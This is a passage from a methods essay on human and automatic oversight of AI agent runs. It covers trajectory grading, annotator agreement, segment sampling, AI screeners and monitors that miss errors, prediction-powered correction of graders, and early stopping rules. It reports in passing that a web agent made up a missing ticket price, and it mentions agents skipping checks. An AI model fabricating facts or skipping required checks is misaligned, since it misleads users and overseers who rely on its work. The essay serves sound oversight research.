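In this study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but if vigilance fades this fast, a judge's verdict on one episode depends on the episode before it. Researchers should therefore randomize the order of episodes separately for each judge.

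### The whole trajectory

An expert who grades the whole trajectory can see mistakes that aren't visible in the final artifact. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) contains 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 steps, in which people identified the earliest decisive error. One agent planned a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At step 74 of 223, it recorded $317 as the price of a room for two nights, although prices in this task are per night. The final itinerary names the room without a price. With the correct price, flights ($596) and lodging ($634) alone come to $1,230. Even with the trajectory, a judge would have to know that prices are per night to catch the mistake, because the search result didn't give the unit.

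People who grade whole trajectories probably don't read them in full. Zhang and colleagues report a typical annotation time of 30 to 40 minutes, about what TRAIL's annotators needed for much shorter records. The middle third of Zhang's travel-planning logs run from 130,000 to 186,000 characters, and each would take an hour and a half to two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The annotators had AI-written activity summaries to help them navigate the logs, and presumably skimmed much of the text. So a whole-trajectory grade is often based on an unrecorded sample of steps that the judge chose. Researchers can at least log which steps each judge opened.

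Reading about the process can also make a wrong result more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each, the last of which was the comparison of two displays described earlier. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and made one up, and only three participants noticed.

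The second study tested summaries of finished runs in three forms, a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text and 15 of 23 with the list. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps looked reasonable. The comparison is weak because each summary was tested on different tasks and the list took the most time. Participants also found the list hard to follow without seeing the agent's process, and it sent them back to the full record most often.

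The third study combined the list with the full record. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this combination and 271 with the ordinary log. The effect is medium-sized, but its 95% interval runs from a large saving of time to a small loss. Accuracy hardly changed, and participants were more confident when they accepted wrong answers. The researchers wrote the lists and highlights by hand, so software that generates them might help less.

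If a study asks whether episodes succeeded, there is a case for having judges check the result against the requirements before they read how the agent got there. Researchers can then ask for a separate verdict on the process, covering any forbidden steps the agent took and any checks it skipped. A single overall grade would mix the two, so a judge who is lenient about process would look inaccurate about results.

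### Do people agree on where a run went wrong?

The annotators in LongRCA Bench were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. They knew that every run had failed, and they had first practiced on 100 runs. Two or three annotators worked independently on each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of annotations. The two annotators picked the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps at most five apart in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart.

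Most of these disagreements were about what had gone wrong rather than its exact position. Two annotators picked the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same agent in the system, and 4% of the time when they blamed different agents. Two experts settled the differences, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs in the final review, some because nobody could determine what had caused the failure.

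Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators mark every faulty step in 50 failed runs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when faults are rare. If two annotators each mark 10% of steps at random, they agree on 82% of them. Annotators who agree on 91% then have a kappa of only 0.5. Qi and colleagues got 0.538 for spotting faulty steps, and 0.378 for deciding whether the agent later repaired the fault, whether it persisted, or whether it had no consequences.

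The same team reports much better agreement on which single step was critical, with a kappa of 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for coding tasks. But these annotators were helped by seeing the details of how the run had failed and the steps that three AI models had proposed. For the coding tasks, the team discarded 24 of 110 runs because no two annotators had agreed. Pairs of annotators picked the same step in 67% of the remaining runs, which would drop to 52% with the discarded runs included.

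Two other teams also gave annotators AI suggestions. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model draft all the labels, and two people then reviewed each run and corrected its labels. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,243 failed runs of web-search agents in *SearchAuditor*. An AI model proposed regions that might contain the error, and one annotator per run confirmed, corrected or discarded them.

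| Study | What the AI gave the annotators | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Summaries of the activity, without judgments | Same step in 40% of pairs |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Proposed steps from three models | Same step in 67% of pairs, or 52% with the discarded runs |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Proposed steps from three models | Same step in 91% of pairs |
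| Zhao and colleagues | A full draft of the labels | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label |
| Liang and colleagues | Suspect regions, with reasons | Unknown, because each run had one annotator |

Agreement is higher where the AI suggested answers. This could be because the suggestions were good, because people who see the same suggestion drift toward it, or because the runs were shorter and the tasks clearer. Qi and colleagues found that each model's proposals matched the final label between 31% and 77% of the time, so no single model dictated the labels, but the proposals could still have influenced the annotators. Testing for that would take a group of annotators who work on the same runs without seeing any proposals.

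Labels with this much disagreement can still be useful for comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues scored six automatic methods for finding the error, then rescored them 10,000 times, each time picking one annotator's label at random for every run. The same method was best at finding the exact step every time. For an oversight study, the low agreement is mainly a reason not to score judges on whether they name the same critical step as the reference expert. Judging whether the episode failed is easier, and two judges can agree on that while blaming different steps.

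### Reading a random sample of segments

Suppose a trajectory has 40 segments, $D$ of them contain a fatal error, and a judge reads $m$ segments at random. The probability that at least one of the fatal errors is among them is

$$1 - \binom{40-D}{m} \Big/ \binom{40}{m}.$$

If a judge reads eight randomly chosen segments of a 40-segment trajectory, the chance of seeing a fatal error is 8/40, or 20%, when the trajectory contains one, and about 50% when it contains three in different segments. To reach an 80% chance, the judge has to read 32 segments in the first case and 17 in the second.

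An episode can contain errors and still succeed. The 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined contained 381 faulty steps, about 7.6 per run, but only one per run was critical, and the agent later repaired 62% of the others. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. A sample of eight segments from a successful run with two repaired errors will include at least one of them 36% of the time, while a sample from a failed run with a single fatal error will include it only 20% of the time. A judge who rejects every episode in which the sample contains an error would reject the successful run more often than the failed one.

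An error can also be impossible to detect from one segment alone. In an example from Qi and colleagues, an airline customer wanted an upgrade for at most $200, and the agent offered business class on the outbound flight for an extra $152. A judge who reads only this step finds correct arithmetic and an offer within the budget. But the offer breaks the airline's policy, which the agent received at the start and which requires the same cabin on every flight in a reservation.

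Averaging over segments makes the problem worse. If 39 of 40 segments are fine and the last one deletes the customer's data, the average score is 97.5%, even though the episode failed. Huang and colleagues list nine steps for the run that named the right actor, and five are faulty, so the run averages 44% despite its correct answer. To know whether an episode succeeded, researchers have to check whether any fatal error remained at the end.

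Sampling segments doesn't save reading time even when researchers only want the overall failure rate. Suppose 30% of episodes fail, each because of one error in one segment, and judges always recognize the error when they read it. Reading 100 trajectories completely gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Reading a fifth of each of 500 trajectories involves the same amount of reading but gives 5.3 points, because the judges miss most of the errors and the researchers have to multiply what they find by five. It also takes 400 more agent runs, and judges have to learn 500 tasks instead of 100.

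Sampling works well for measuring behavior that occurs in many segments, such as skipping a check. Suppose half of the episodes come from an agent setup that skips the check in 20% of segments and the other half from one that never skips it. Reading all 40 segments of ten episodes gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points on the average skip rate. Reading eight segments from each of 50 episodes, also 400 segments in total, gives 2.0 points.

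### Choosing segments by phase or by suspicion

In stratified sampling, researchers divide the trajectory into parts and draw a fixed number of segments from each. A purely random sample of eight segments from a 40-segment trajectory misses the last quarter entirely 8% of the time. Drawing two from each quarter prevents this, but if only one segment is fatal, the grader still has a 20% chance of reading it.

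The chance of reading the segment with the critical error rises only if judges read more of the parts where errors are common, and those parts differ between kinds of work. Zhao and colleagues found that half of the decisive errors in their command-line runs came by step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. For web search agents, Liang and colleagues found 46% of the critical errors in the final third. Using that finding to take half of the eight segments from the final third would raise the chance of reading the critical one only from 20% to 22%.

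An AI model or a simple rule can do better than random sampling by flagging suspect segments. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AI readers instead of people. The steps an AI model selected for examination included the decisive step in 51% of runs, compared with 19.5% for an equally large random selection. The final diagnosis improved less, from 22% to 28% correct, because the AI reader often chose the wrong step even when the selection included the decisive one.

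If judges read suspect segments more often, the errors they find are no longer representative. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Each segment $i$ has a known probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample, and each error found there counts as $1/\pi_i$ errors:

$$\hat{E} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the number of errors the judge found in segment $i$. Suppose the AI flags 10 of 40 segments, and the flagged ones contain the fatal error in 80% of failed episodes. If the judge reads six flagged segments and two others, an error in a flagged segment counts as 10/6, or 1.67, and an error elsewhere counts as 30/2, or 15. The table compares four ways to spend the same eight segments per episode on 100 failed episodes with one fatal error each.

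| Segments the judge reads | Fatal errors found | Standard error of the estimated total of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 at random | 20 | 20 |
| 4 flagged, 4 others | 35 | 16 |
| 6 flagged, 2 others | 49 | 18 |
| 8 flagged | 64 | No valid estimate |

Reading only flagged segments finds the most errors but gives no information about the other 30 segments. An even split finds fewer errors but gives the best estimate of the total, because a few errors with a weight of 15 make an estimate very noisy. In general, the estimate is most precise when a segment's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its expected number of errors. Here a flagged segment is 12 times as likely as an unflagged one to contain the fatal error, so judges should read flagged segments about 3.5 times as often, which is close to the even split.

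The weights correct totals and rates over many episodes, but they can't correct the verdict on a single episode if the judge didn't read the segment containing the fatal error.

### When an AI tells judges where to look

Having an AI screen the trajectory first could save experts a lot of reading. The search runs in Liang and colleagues' collection average 65,000 tokens, or more than three hours of reading, and three quarters of that is text the agent's tools returned. An expert who checks three suggested passages might finish in half an hour. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report how much time their annotators saved.

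Screeners still miss many critical errors. The best method that Liang and colleagues tested had GPT-5.5 read each run in three different ways and compare the results. It found the exact critical step in 45% of runs and a step within the annotator's accepted range in 59%. A judge who looked only at the suggested step would therefore miss the critical error in about four runs out of ten. Real performance could be worse, because the annotators also started from AI suggestions and may have favored errors that AI models notice. The method was also told that every run had failed, whereas a screener in an oversight study must handle successful episodes too.

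Zhao and colleagues tested an AI monitor that read the beginning of a run and predicted whether the agent had already made an error it wouldn't recover from. The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of such cases when given just the task's name and 29% when also given the requirements. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored instructions, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%. A judge who reviewed only the flagged runs would miss most failures.

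The effect of screening on accuracy depends on whether judges also search the segments the screener didn't flag. Suppose an unaided judge finds half of all fatal errors. A screener flags the right segment in 60% of failed episodes, and the judge recognizes 90% of the errors in those segments. If the judge reads only the flagged segments, they find 54% of the errors, slightly more than without the screener. If they also search the rest as carefully as an unaided judge would, they find 74%. In a study that limits judging time, they may be unable to do both.

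The narrower search also affects reference verdicts. As with automatic graders, a screener that resembles the assistant under test would miss some of the same errors, and reference experts guided by its flags would then miss them too. The experts should therefore start from the request and the artifact, and record their own view before they see any flags.

Researchers can check what a screener overlooks by mixing randomly chosen, unflagged segments into what the judges read, without marking which are which. This takes many segments, because if judges find no errors in $n$ of them, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per segment, at 95% confidence. With 60 segments, that limit is 5%, so an episode with 30 unflagged segments could still contain an average of 1.5 overlooked errors. To show that the screener overlooks less than one error per ten such episodes, judges would have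 to read about 900 unflagged segments without finding any errors, which is as many as 30 episodes contain.

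## Can automatic grades stretch a small number of expert grades?

An AI screener that misses the decisive step in four out of ten episodes may still correctly judge whether an episode succeeded, and it is cheap enough to run on every episode. Researchers can't simply average its grades, because automatic graders make systematic mistakes. But if experts also grade a random subset of the episodes, researchers can estimate the screener's average error and correct for it.

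Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. Every unit gets a cheap measurement, and a random subset also gets an expensive one. Machine learning researchers know it as prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a model's predictions. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that the main estimators are equivalent to older ones from survey sampling.

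### Correcting the automatic average

Suppose an agent produces 200 episodes, and an automatic grader passes 60% of them. Experts grade a random 50 and pass 50%, while the grader passed 62% of the same 50. The grader's pass rate was 12 points too high on that sample, so the corrected success rate is 60 − 12 = 48%.

The general formula adds a weight $\lambda$ for how much to trust the grader:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

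Here $\bar y_n$ is the experts' average on their $n$ episodes, $\bar f_n$ is the grader's average on the same episodes, and $\bar f_N$ is its average on all $N$. A weight of 1 gives the 48% above. A weight of 0 ignores the grader and gives the experts' 50%. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed estimating the best weight from the data. The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_y^2 - \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(y,f) - \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)\right],$$

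where $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the experts' and the grader's verdicts. It is smallest at $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(y,f)/\sigma_f^2$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left[1 - \rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\right].$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the expert and automatic verdicts. When automatic grades are plentiful, $n/N$ is close to zero and the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives equivalent formulas and recommends this as a rule of thumb, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of expert grades a study needs. For pass/fail verdicts, the paper shows that no unbiased method can reduce the variance further with the same automatic grades in a large sample.

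Now suppose that the experts and the grader each pass half of all episodes and agree on a share $a$ of them. Both pass $a/2$ of the episodes, so the covariance is $a/2 - 1/4$. Each variance is $1/4$, which makes the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{a/2 - 1/4}{1/4} = 2a - 1.$$

The best weight is also $2a-1$. With a weight of 1, the variance per expert grade is the share of disagreements, $1-a$, compared with 0.25 for expert grades alone, so the correction only helps if the automatic grader agrees with the experts more than 75% of the time.

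| Agreement with experts | Correlation | Change in variance, weight of 1 | Change in variance, best weight | What 50 expert grades are worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | +36% | −10% | 56 |
| 71% | 0.42 | +16% | −18% | 61 |
| 80% | 0.60 | −20% | −36% | 78 |
| 90% | 0.80 | −60% | −64% | 139 |
| 95% | 0.90 | −80% | −81% | 263 |

In GDPval, an automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On similar work, a grader that agreed with experts as often as they agree with each other would reduce the variance by only about 18%. The benefit is smaller when the number of episodes is limited. If a grader agrees with experts 80% of the time, combining it with 50 expert grades is worth 68 expert grades when there are 200 episodes in total, compared with 78 when episodes are unlimited.

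### How good automatic graders are on long tasks

Lù and colleagues tested automatic judges on AgentHorizon's long computer tasks. The best one, GPT-5.5 working through the Codex coding tool, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the harder items and 92.6% on the easier ones. They counted an item as hard if at most 18 of 24 verdicts, eight from each of three other models, matched the reference.

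A grader's value also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the grader accepts a share $s$ of successes and rejects a share $t$ of failures, and the true success rate is $p$, it passes a share $q = sp + (1-t)(1-p)$ of all episodes. The formulas of Chen and colleagues then give

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(s+t-1)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The GPT-5.5 judge accepted 71.8% of successes and rejected 90.0% of failures on the hard items. At those rates, $\rho^2$ is 0.40 for an agent that succeeds half of the time, so the judge's verdicts could reduce the variance by 40%. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, $\rho^2$ is only 0.15, and the uncorrected pass rate would be 66%, far below the true 90%.

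These rates may not carry over to real agent failures. The benchmark's failures come from swapped instructions, and Lù and colleagues note that it doesn't cover loops, crashes or gradual drift, which may be easier to spot. They also didn't measure how well independent annotators agree, so some of the judge's apparent errors could be errors in the reference labels.

An automatic grader's setup can matter as much as its model. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once and 80.9% when it could inspect the recording with tools, while Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4% with the same change. Researchers have to settle on the setup before the experts start grading, because the experts' corrections apply only to the grader they checked.

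It might seem cheaper to skip the experts and borrow a grader's error rates from a benchmark. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an older correction for known error rates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + t - 1}{s + t - 1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the grader's pass rate. With the rates above and a true success rate of 50%, the grader passes 40.9% and the formula correctly returns 50%. But if the grader rejects only 80% of the failures in the new study, it passes 45.9%, and the formula with the benchmark's 90% returns 58%. That is why the paper estimates both rates from a calibration set with trusted labels, and those labels need expert time too.

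### When there are only twenty expert grades

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their weighted intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". That holds for large samples. In a small study, the same few expert grades have to establish both the success rate and how far to trust the grader. Mani and colleagues calculated what this costs. For normally distributed scores, the weighted estimate beats the experts' plain average only if

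$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

With 20 expert grades, the correlation has to exceed 0.24. The 66% grader, with a correlation of 0.32, clears that threshold, but by their formula it reduces the variance by about 4% instead of 10%. (Pass/fail verdicts aren't normally distributed, so this is a rough guide.)

The confidence interval can also be too narrow, because the usual calculation treats the weight as known. In an experiment where predictions of protein structure correlated at 0.81 with the truth, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting fixes much of this by choosing the weight on one half of the expert grades, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. But each weight then comes from only ten grades, and the correlation required for automatic grades to improve the estimate rises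 to 0.35. With cross-fitting, the 66% grader makes the estimate slightly worse than one from expert grades alone.

Arawjo found similar limits in simulations. He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and his software's cutoff of 15 items also applies to the human labels. He found that gains become worthwhile when $\rho^2$ reaches about 0.4, and he advises against using a grader whose $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. For balanced pass/fail verdicts, a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 corresponds to 82% agreement and 0.2 to 72%. GPT-5.5 is close to the upper value on the hard AgentHorizon items, and GDPval's automatic grader is below the lower one.

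Automatic grades can need correction even when they agree closely with expert grades. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader with a kappa of 0.81, usually called almost perfect agreement, produced false positives 37% of the time when he ran the test on its uncorrected verdicts. This happens when the grader's errors favor one condition. He also built an example in which an AI gave feedback on 60 practice interviews under two sets of instructions. One set produced shorter and better feedback, but the automatic grader gave longer feedback higher scores and found essentially no difference, putting the better instructions 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. After a correction based on 15 hand-graded items per condition, the better instructions came out 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5 points he had built into the data.

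The correction also assumes that the grader never learned from the episodes experts use to check it. If it did, its errors on those episodes will be unusually small and, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the intervals will be too narrow. Arawjo applies this even to informal changes, such as rewording the grader's prompt after looking at a few disagreements. Researchers should use separate episodes to make such changes.

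### Letting tests decide which work experts review

Experts can also save time by reviewing only work that passes an automatic check. METR did this in a March 2026 study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects that grades each proposed code change, or patch, by running tests. METR wanted to know how many passing patches would satisfy the projects' maintainers.

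Four active maintainers from three projects, covering 95 of the 500 issues, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests and removed debugging files that the agents had left behind.

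Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR counted the remaining failures as rejections without review, which saved the maintainers about 170 reviews. To check this assumption, it had them review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 human patches, a random half of those the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

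On average, the maintainers' normalized acceptance rate was 24.2 points lower than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the normalization, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but this difference isn't significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5).

The trend comes from only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference in trend fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the difference went in the opposite direction. METR calls the trend only suggestive.

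The size of the gap is also less certain than a standard error of 2.7 suggests. METR calculated that figure with a bootstrap that resampled individual patches, which leaves out three other sources of error:

- The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error to roughly 4.3 points.
- METR didn't choose the 31 failed patches at random. Even if it had, one mistake in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of 18%, which would cut the gap roughly in half. METR corrected for 3.7% and got similar results to its main analysis.
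- Four reviewers are a small sample of maintainers, the same problem that radiologists' reader studies have. The gap was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Treating these as a sample of three projects gives a standard error of 7.6 points, and an interval that includes zero.

Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards than Sphinx or just a stricter reviewer. Scikit-learn had two, and METR divided the patches between them at random, which lets us compare the two. Maintainers were stricter than the tests in all three projects, so they would almost certainly reject many patches that pass the tests. It is much less certain how much stricter than the tests other maintainers would be.

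METR's design would have been a form of two-phase sampling if the maintainers had also reviewed a random sample of the patches that failed automatic grading. Each patch in that sample would have represented several unreviewed ones, and METR wouldn't have had to assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed.

### Sending experts the disputed cases

Researchers with two automatic graders may want to have experts focus on the episodes where the graders disagree. Falck and colleagues did this to choose between two graders for attempts at reproducing figures from scientific papers. One used a scoring guide written for each task, and the other used the same general instructions for every task.

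From 131 suitable tasks, the researchers kept those on which both graders gave the six attempts widely spread scores. From these, they chose the ten tasks on which the graders disagreed most, with at most one per paper. Nineteen people produced 76 rankings of the attempts. When the two graders ordered a pair of attempts differently, people agreed with the task-specific grader 63% of the time (p = 0.109), so the study didn't clearly establish which grader was better.

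Choosing disputed cases makes sense for comparing the two graders, because a pair that both order the same way can't show which is closer to the experts. But the sample can't show how often either grader is right overall. If the graders ordered 10% of all pairs differently and experts sided with the better one on 63% of those, its agreement with the experts across all pairs would be only 2.6 percentage points higher than the other's. This calculation assumes that the 63% holds for all disputed pairs, but Falck and colleagues picked the most disputed tasks.

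In a second study, Falck and colleagues collected 41 rankings comparing their agent, Faraday, with Claude and Codex, but only on tasks where the task-specific grader scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both on a scale from 0 to 1. People also put Faraday first in 29 of the rankings. Falck and colleagues say this only shows whether people agree with the grader when its scores show a clear advantage, not whether people prefer Faraday on average.

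Researchers who want an overall success rate can still have experts grade a larger share of the disputed episodes, as long as every episode has a known chance of selection. Suppose two automatic graders agree on 75% of episodes, and the first is right on 90% of those but only half of the disputed ones, which makes it right on 80% overall. With 50 expert grades alone, the standard error is 7.1 points. Adding plenty of automatic grades lowers it to 5.7 points with a random sample and the best weight on the automatic grades, and to 4.9 points if the researchers sample and correct the agreed and disputed episodes separately. The best split is 32 agreed episodes and 18 disputed ones.

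Using all 50 expert grades on episodes where the automatic graders disagree would require the researchers to assume that the graders are right whenever they agree. If the graders' shared mistakes are all failures that both accepted, the estimated success rate would be 7.5 points too high. Most prediction-powered methods also assume that the choice of episodes for experts to grade doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for comparing models that allows the choice to depend on them.

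### Saving reference verdicts in an oversight study

An automatic grade doesn't show how a person would have judged an episode with or without an assistant, so it can't replace the human judgments in an oversight study. It can supplement the reference verdicts used to score those judgments.

Suppose researchers want to measure how often non-expert judges grade episodes correctly. The judges grade 100 episodes at $43 per judgment, and a panel of three experts establishes the right verdict on a random 30 of them at $778 per episode. The researchers score all 100 judgments against an automatic grade, then use the 30 panel verdicts to correct the result. If the judges are right 70% of the time, the automatic grader is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the estimate is about as precise as one from 39 panel verdicts alone. The 70 extra episodes cost about $5,100, including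 $30 per agent run, while getting the same precision from additional panels would cost about $7,400.

If an assistant shares the automatic grader's mistakes, judges who follow it look more accurate than they are, so the researchers have to make the correction separately for each condition.

When each episode is judged under both conditions, a study can save more without using an automatic grader. Only the episodes on which the two verdicts differ affect the difference in accuracy, and researchers can find them without knowing the right verdict. In the earlier paired example, the two verdicts differed on 30% of the 57 episodes needed. The panel therefore has to review only 17 episodes, and the cost of judgments and reference verdicts falls from $73,900 to about $43,000.

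The panel shouldn't know that it is seeing only disputed episodes. To estimate how accurate the judges were in either condition, a study also needs the panel to review a random sample of the episodes on which the verdicts agreed.

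## When can a study stop early without misleading itself?

Experts finish their judgments over weeks, so researchers can see early results long before the last episode is judged. Suppose the assistant looks clearly better after 30 of the 57 episodes in the paired study. Judging the other 27 would cost another $14,000, so researchers have a reason to test the result after every batch and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05.

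Testing repeatedly as data comes in makes false positives much more common. If the assistant has no effect and the researchers test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, they will find a significant difference at some point 14% of the time. (Five tests on separate data would give 23%, but here each test reuses the earlier data.) Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a medical trial of a treatment that did nothing. About 40% of the way through, 45 patients had a good outcome in one group and 29 in the other, which gives p = 0.042. The same gap of 16 patients at the end of the trial gives p = 0.212.

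### Stricter thresholds at every look

Clinical researchers solve this with a group-sequential design, in which they plan each look at the data in advance and require stronger evidence at each look than they would for a single test. Pocock's version (1977) uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's (1979) is very strict early and relaxes later. With five equal batches, its z-score threshold at look $k$ is $2.04\sqrt{5/k}$. Both versions keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

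| Look | False positives so far if every look uses p < 0.05 | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | z > 2.41 (p < 0.016) | z > 4.56 (p < 0.00001) |
| 2 | 8.3% | z > 2.41 (p < 0.016) | z > 3.23 (p < 0.0013) |
| 3 | 10.7% | z > 2.41 (p < 0.016) | z > 2.63 (p < 0.0084) |
| 4 | 12.6% | z > 2.41 (p < 0.016) | z > 2.28 (p < 0.023) |
| 5 | 14.2% | z > 2.41 (p < 0.016) | z > 2.04 (p < 0.041) |

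Stricter thresholds reduce power, so to keep it at 80%, the 57-episode study needs up to 70 episodes with Pocock's thresholds and up to 59 with O'Brien and Fleming's. If the 20-point gain is real, the study stops after an average of about 46 or 47 episodes with either set of thresholds, nearly a fifth fewer than 57. If the assistant makes no difference, the study almost always runs to the end, averaging 68 episodes with Pocock's thresholds and 58 with O'Brien and Fleming's.

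Statisticians disagree about which thresholds to use. Ciolino and colleagues find O'Brien and Fleming's the most intuitive, because the final threshold is close to the usual 0.05. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) recommends Pocock's after comparing designs for animal experiments with about 50 subjects. For an expert study with a fixed budget, I would choose O'Brien and Fleming's, since 59 episodes are easier to afford than 70.

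Both designs assume equal batches, but experts rarely finish on schedule. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, lets the timing vary. The researchers fix in advance how much of the 5% they may have used up once they have a share $t$ of the planned data. A function that behaves like Pocock's design is

$$\alpha(t) = 0.05\,\ln\bigl(1 + (e-1)\,t\bigr).$$

If the first look comes after 17 of 60 episodes instead of 12, $t$ is 0.28 and the researchers may spend 0.020, so the first threshold is p < 0.020. They set each later threshold so that the chance of first crossing a threshold at that look equals the newly available amount. They can move a look because an expert fell ill, but not because the results seem promising.

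### Stopping when success looks unlikely

*Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014) points out that the original Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming tests never stop early to accept that there is no difference. Researchers who also want to abandon hopeless studies need a futility rule. A common one uses conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far:

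$$CP = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sqrt{t} + \eta\,(1-t) - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the current test statistic and $\eta$ is its expected value at the end of the study, which is 2.8 if the effect is as large as the researchers planned for.

Conditional power depends heavily on $\eta$. Suppose half the episodes are in and nine pairs of verdicts are discordant, five in the assistant's favor and four against, so $z$ is 0.33. Conditional power is then 32% if the planned effect is real and 2% if the current trend continues. Ciolino and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the usual cutoff, so the study would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second. Futility stopping doesn't raise the false positive rate, but it lowers power because some studies of useful assistants start badly.

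Researchers who use human preferences to compare AI models face the same decision. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate how many the full study needs. In one example, people preferred the new model in 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which implies that the full study needs about 731 for 90% power. If researchers can't collect that many, Lee recommends reporting the comparison as underpowered. But a pilot this small gives only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the 56% figure runs from 42% to 69%, and a true preference of 65% would require only about 117 judgments.

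### Wald's test, one discordant pair at a time

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, checks the evidence after every observation and can stop for either conclusion. It suits paired judging, where only the discordant pairs count. The researchers choose two hypotheses, for example that 50% of discordant pairs favor the assistant (no effect) or that 80% do. A favorable pair multiplies the evidence for the second hypothesis by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and an unfavorable one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After $f$ favorable and $u$ unfavorable pairs, the ratio is

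$$\Lambda = 1.6^{f} \times 0.4^{u}.$$

For a one-sided false positive rate $\alpha$ of 5% and a power $1-\beta$ of 80%, the study announces a benefit when $\Lambda$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha = 16$, and stops for lack of benefit when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha) = 0.21$. Six favorable pairs in a row end the study, because $1.6^6$ is 16.8. So do two unfavorable pairs at the start, because $0.4^2$ is 0.16. One unfavorable pair cancels almost exactly two favorable ones, so researchers can keep score by hand. They add 1 for a favorable pair, subtract 2 for an unfavorable one, and stop at +6 or −4. (The shortcut matches the exact rule for at least the first 35 discordant pairs.)

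The best comparison is a fixed study of 18 discordant pairs that announces a benefit if at least 13 are favorable. Its error rates are almost the same as those of Wald's test, as an exact calculation shows:

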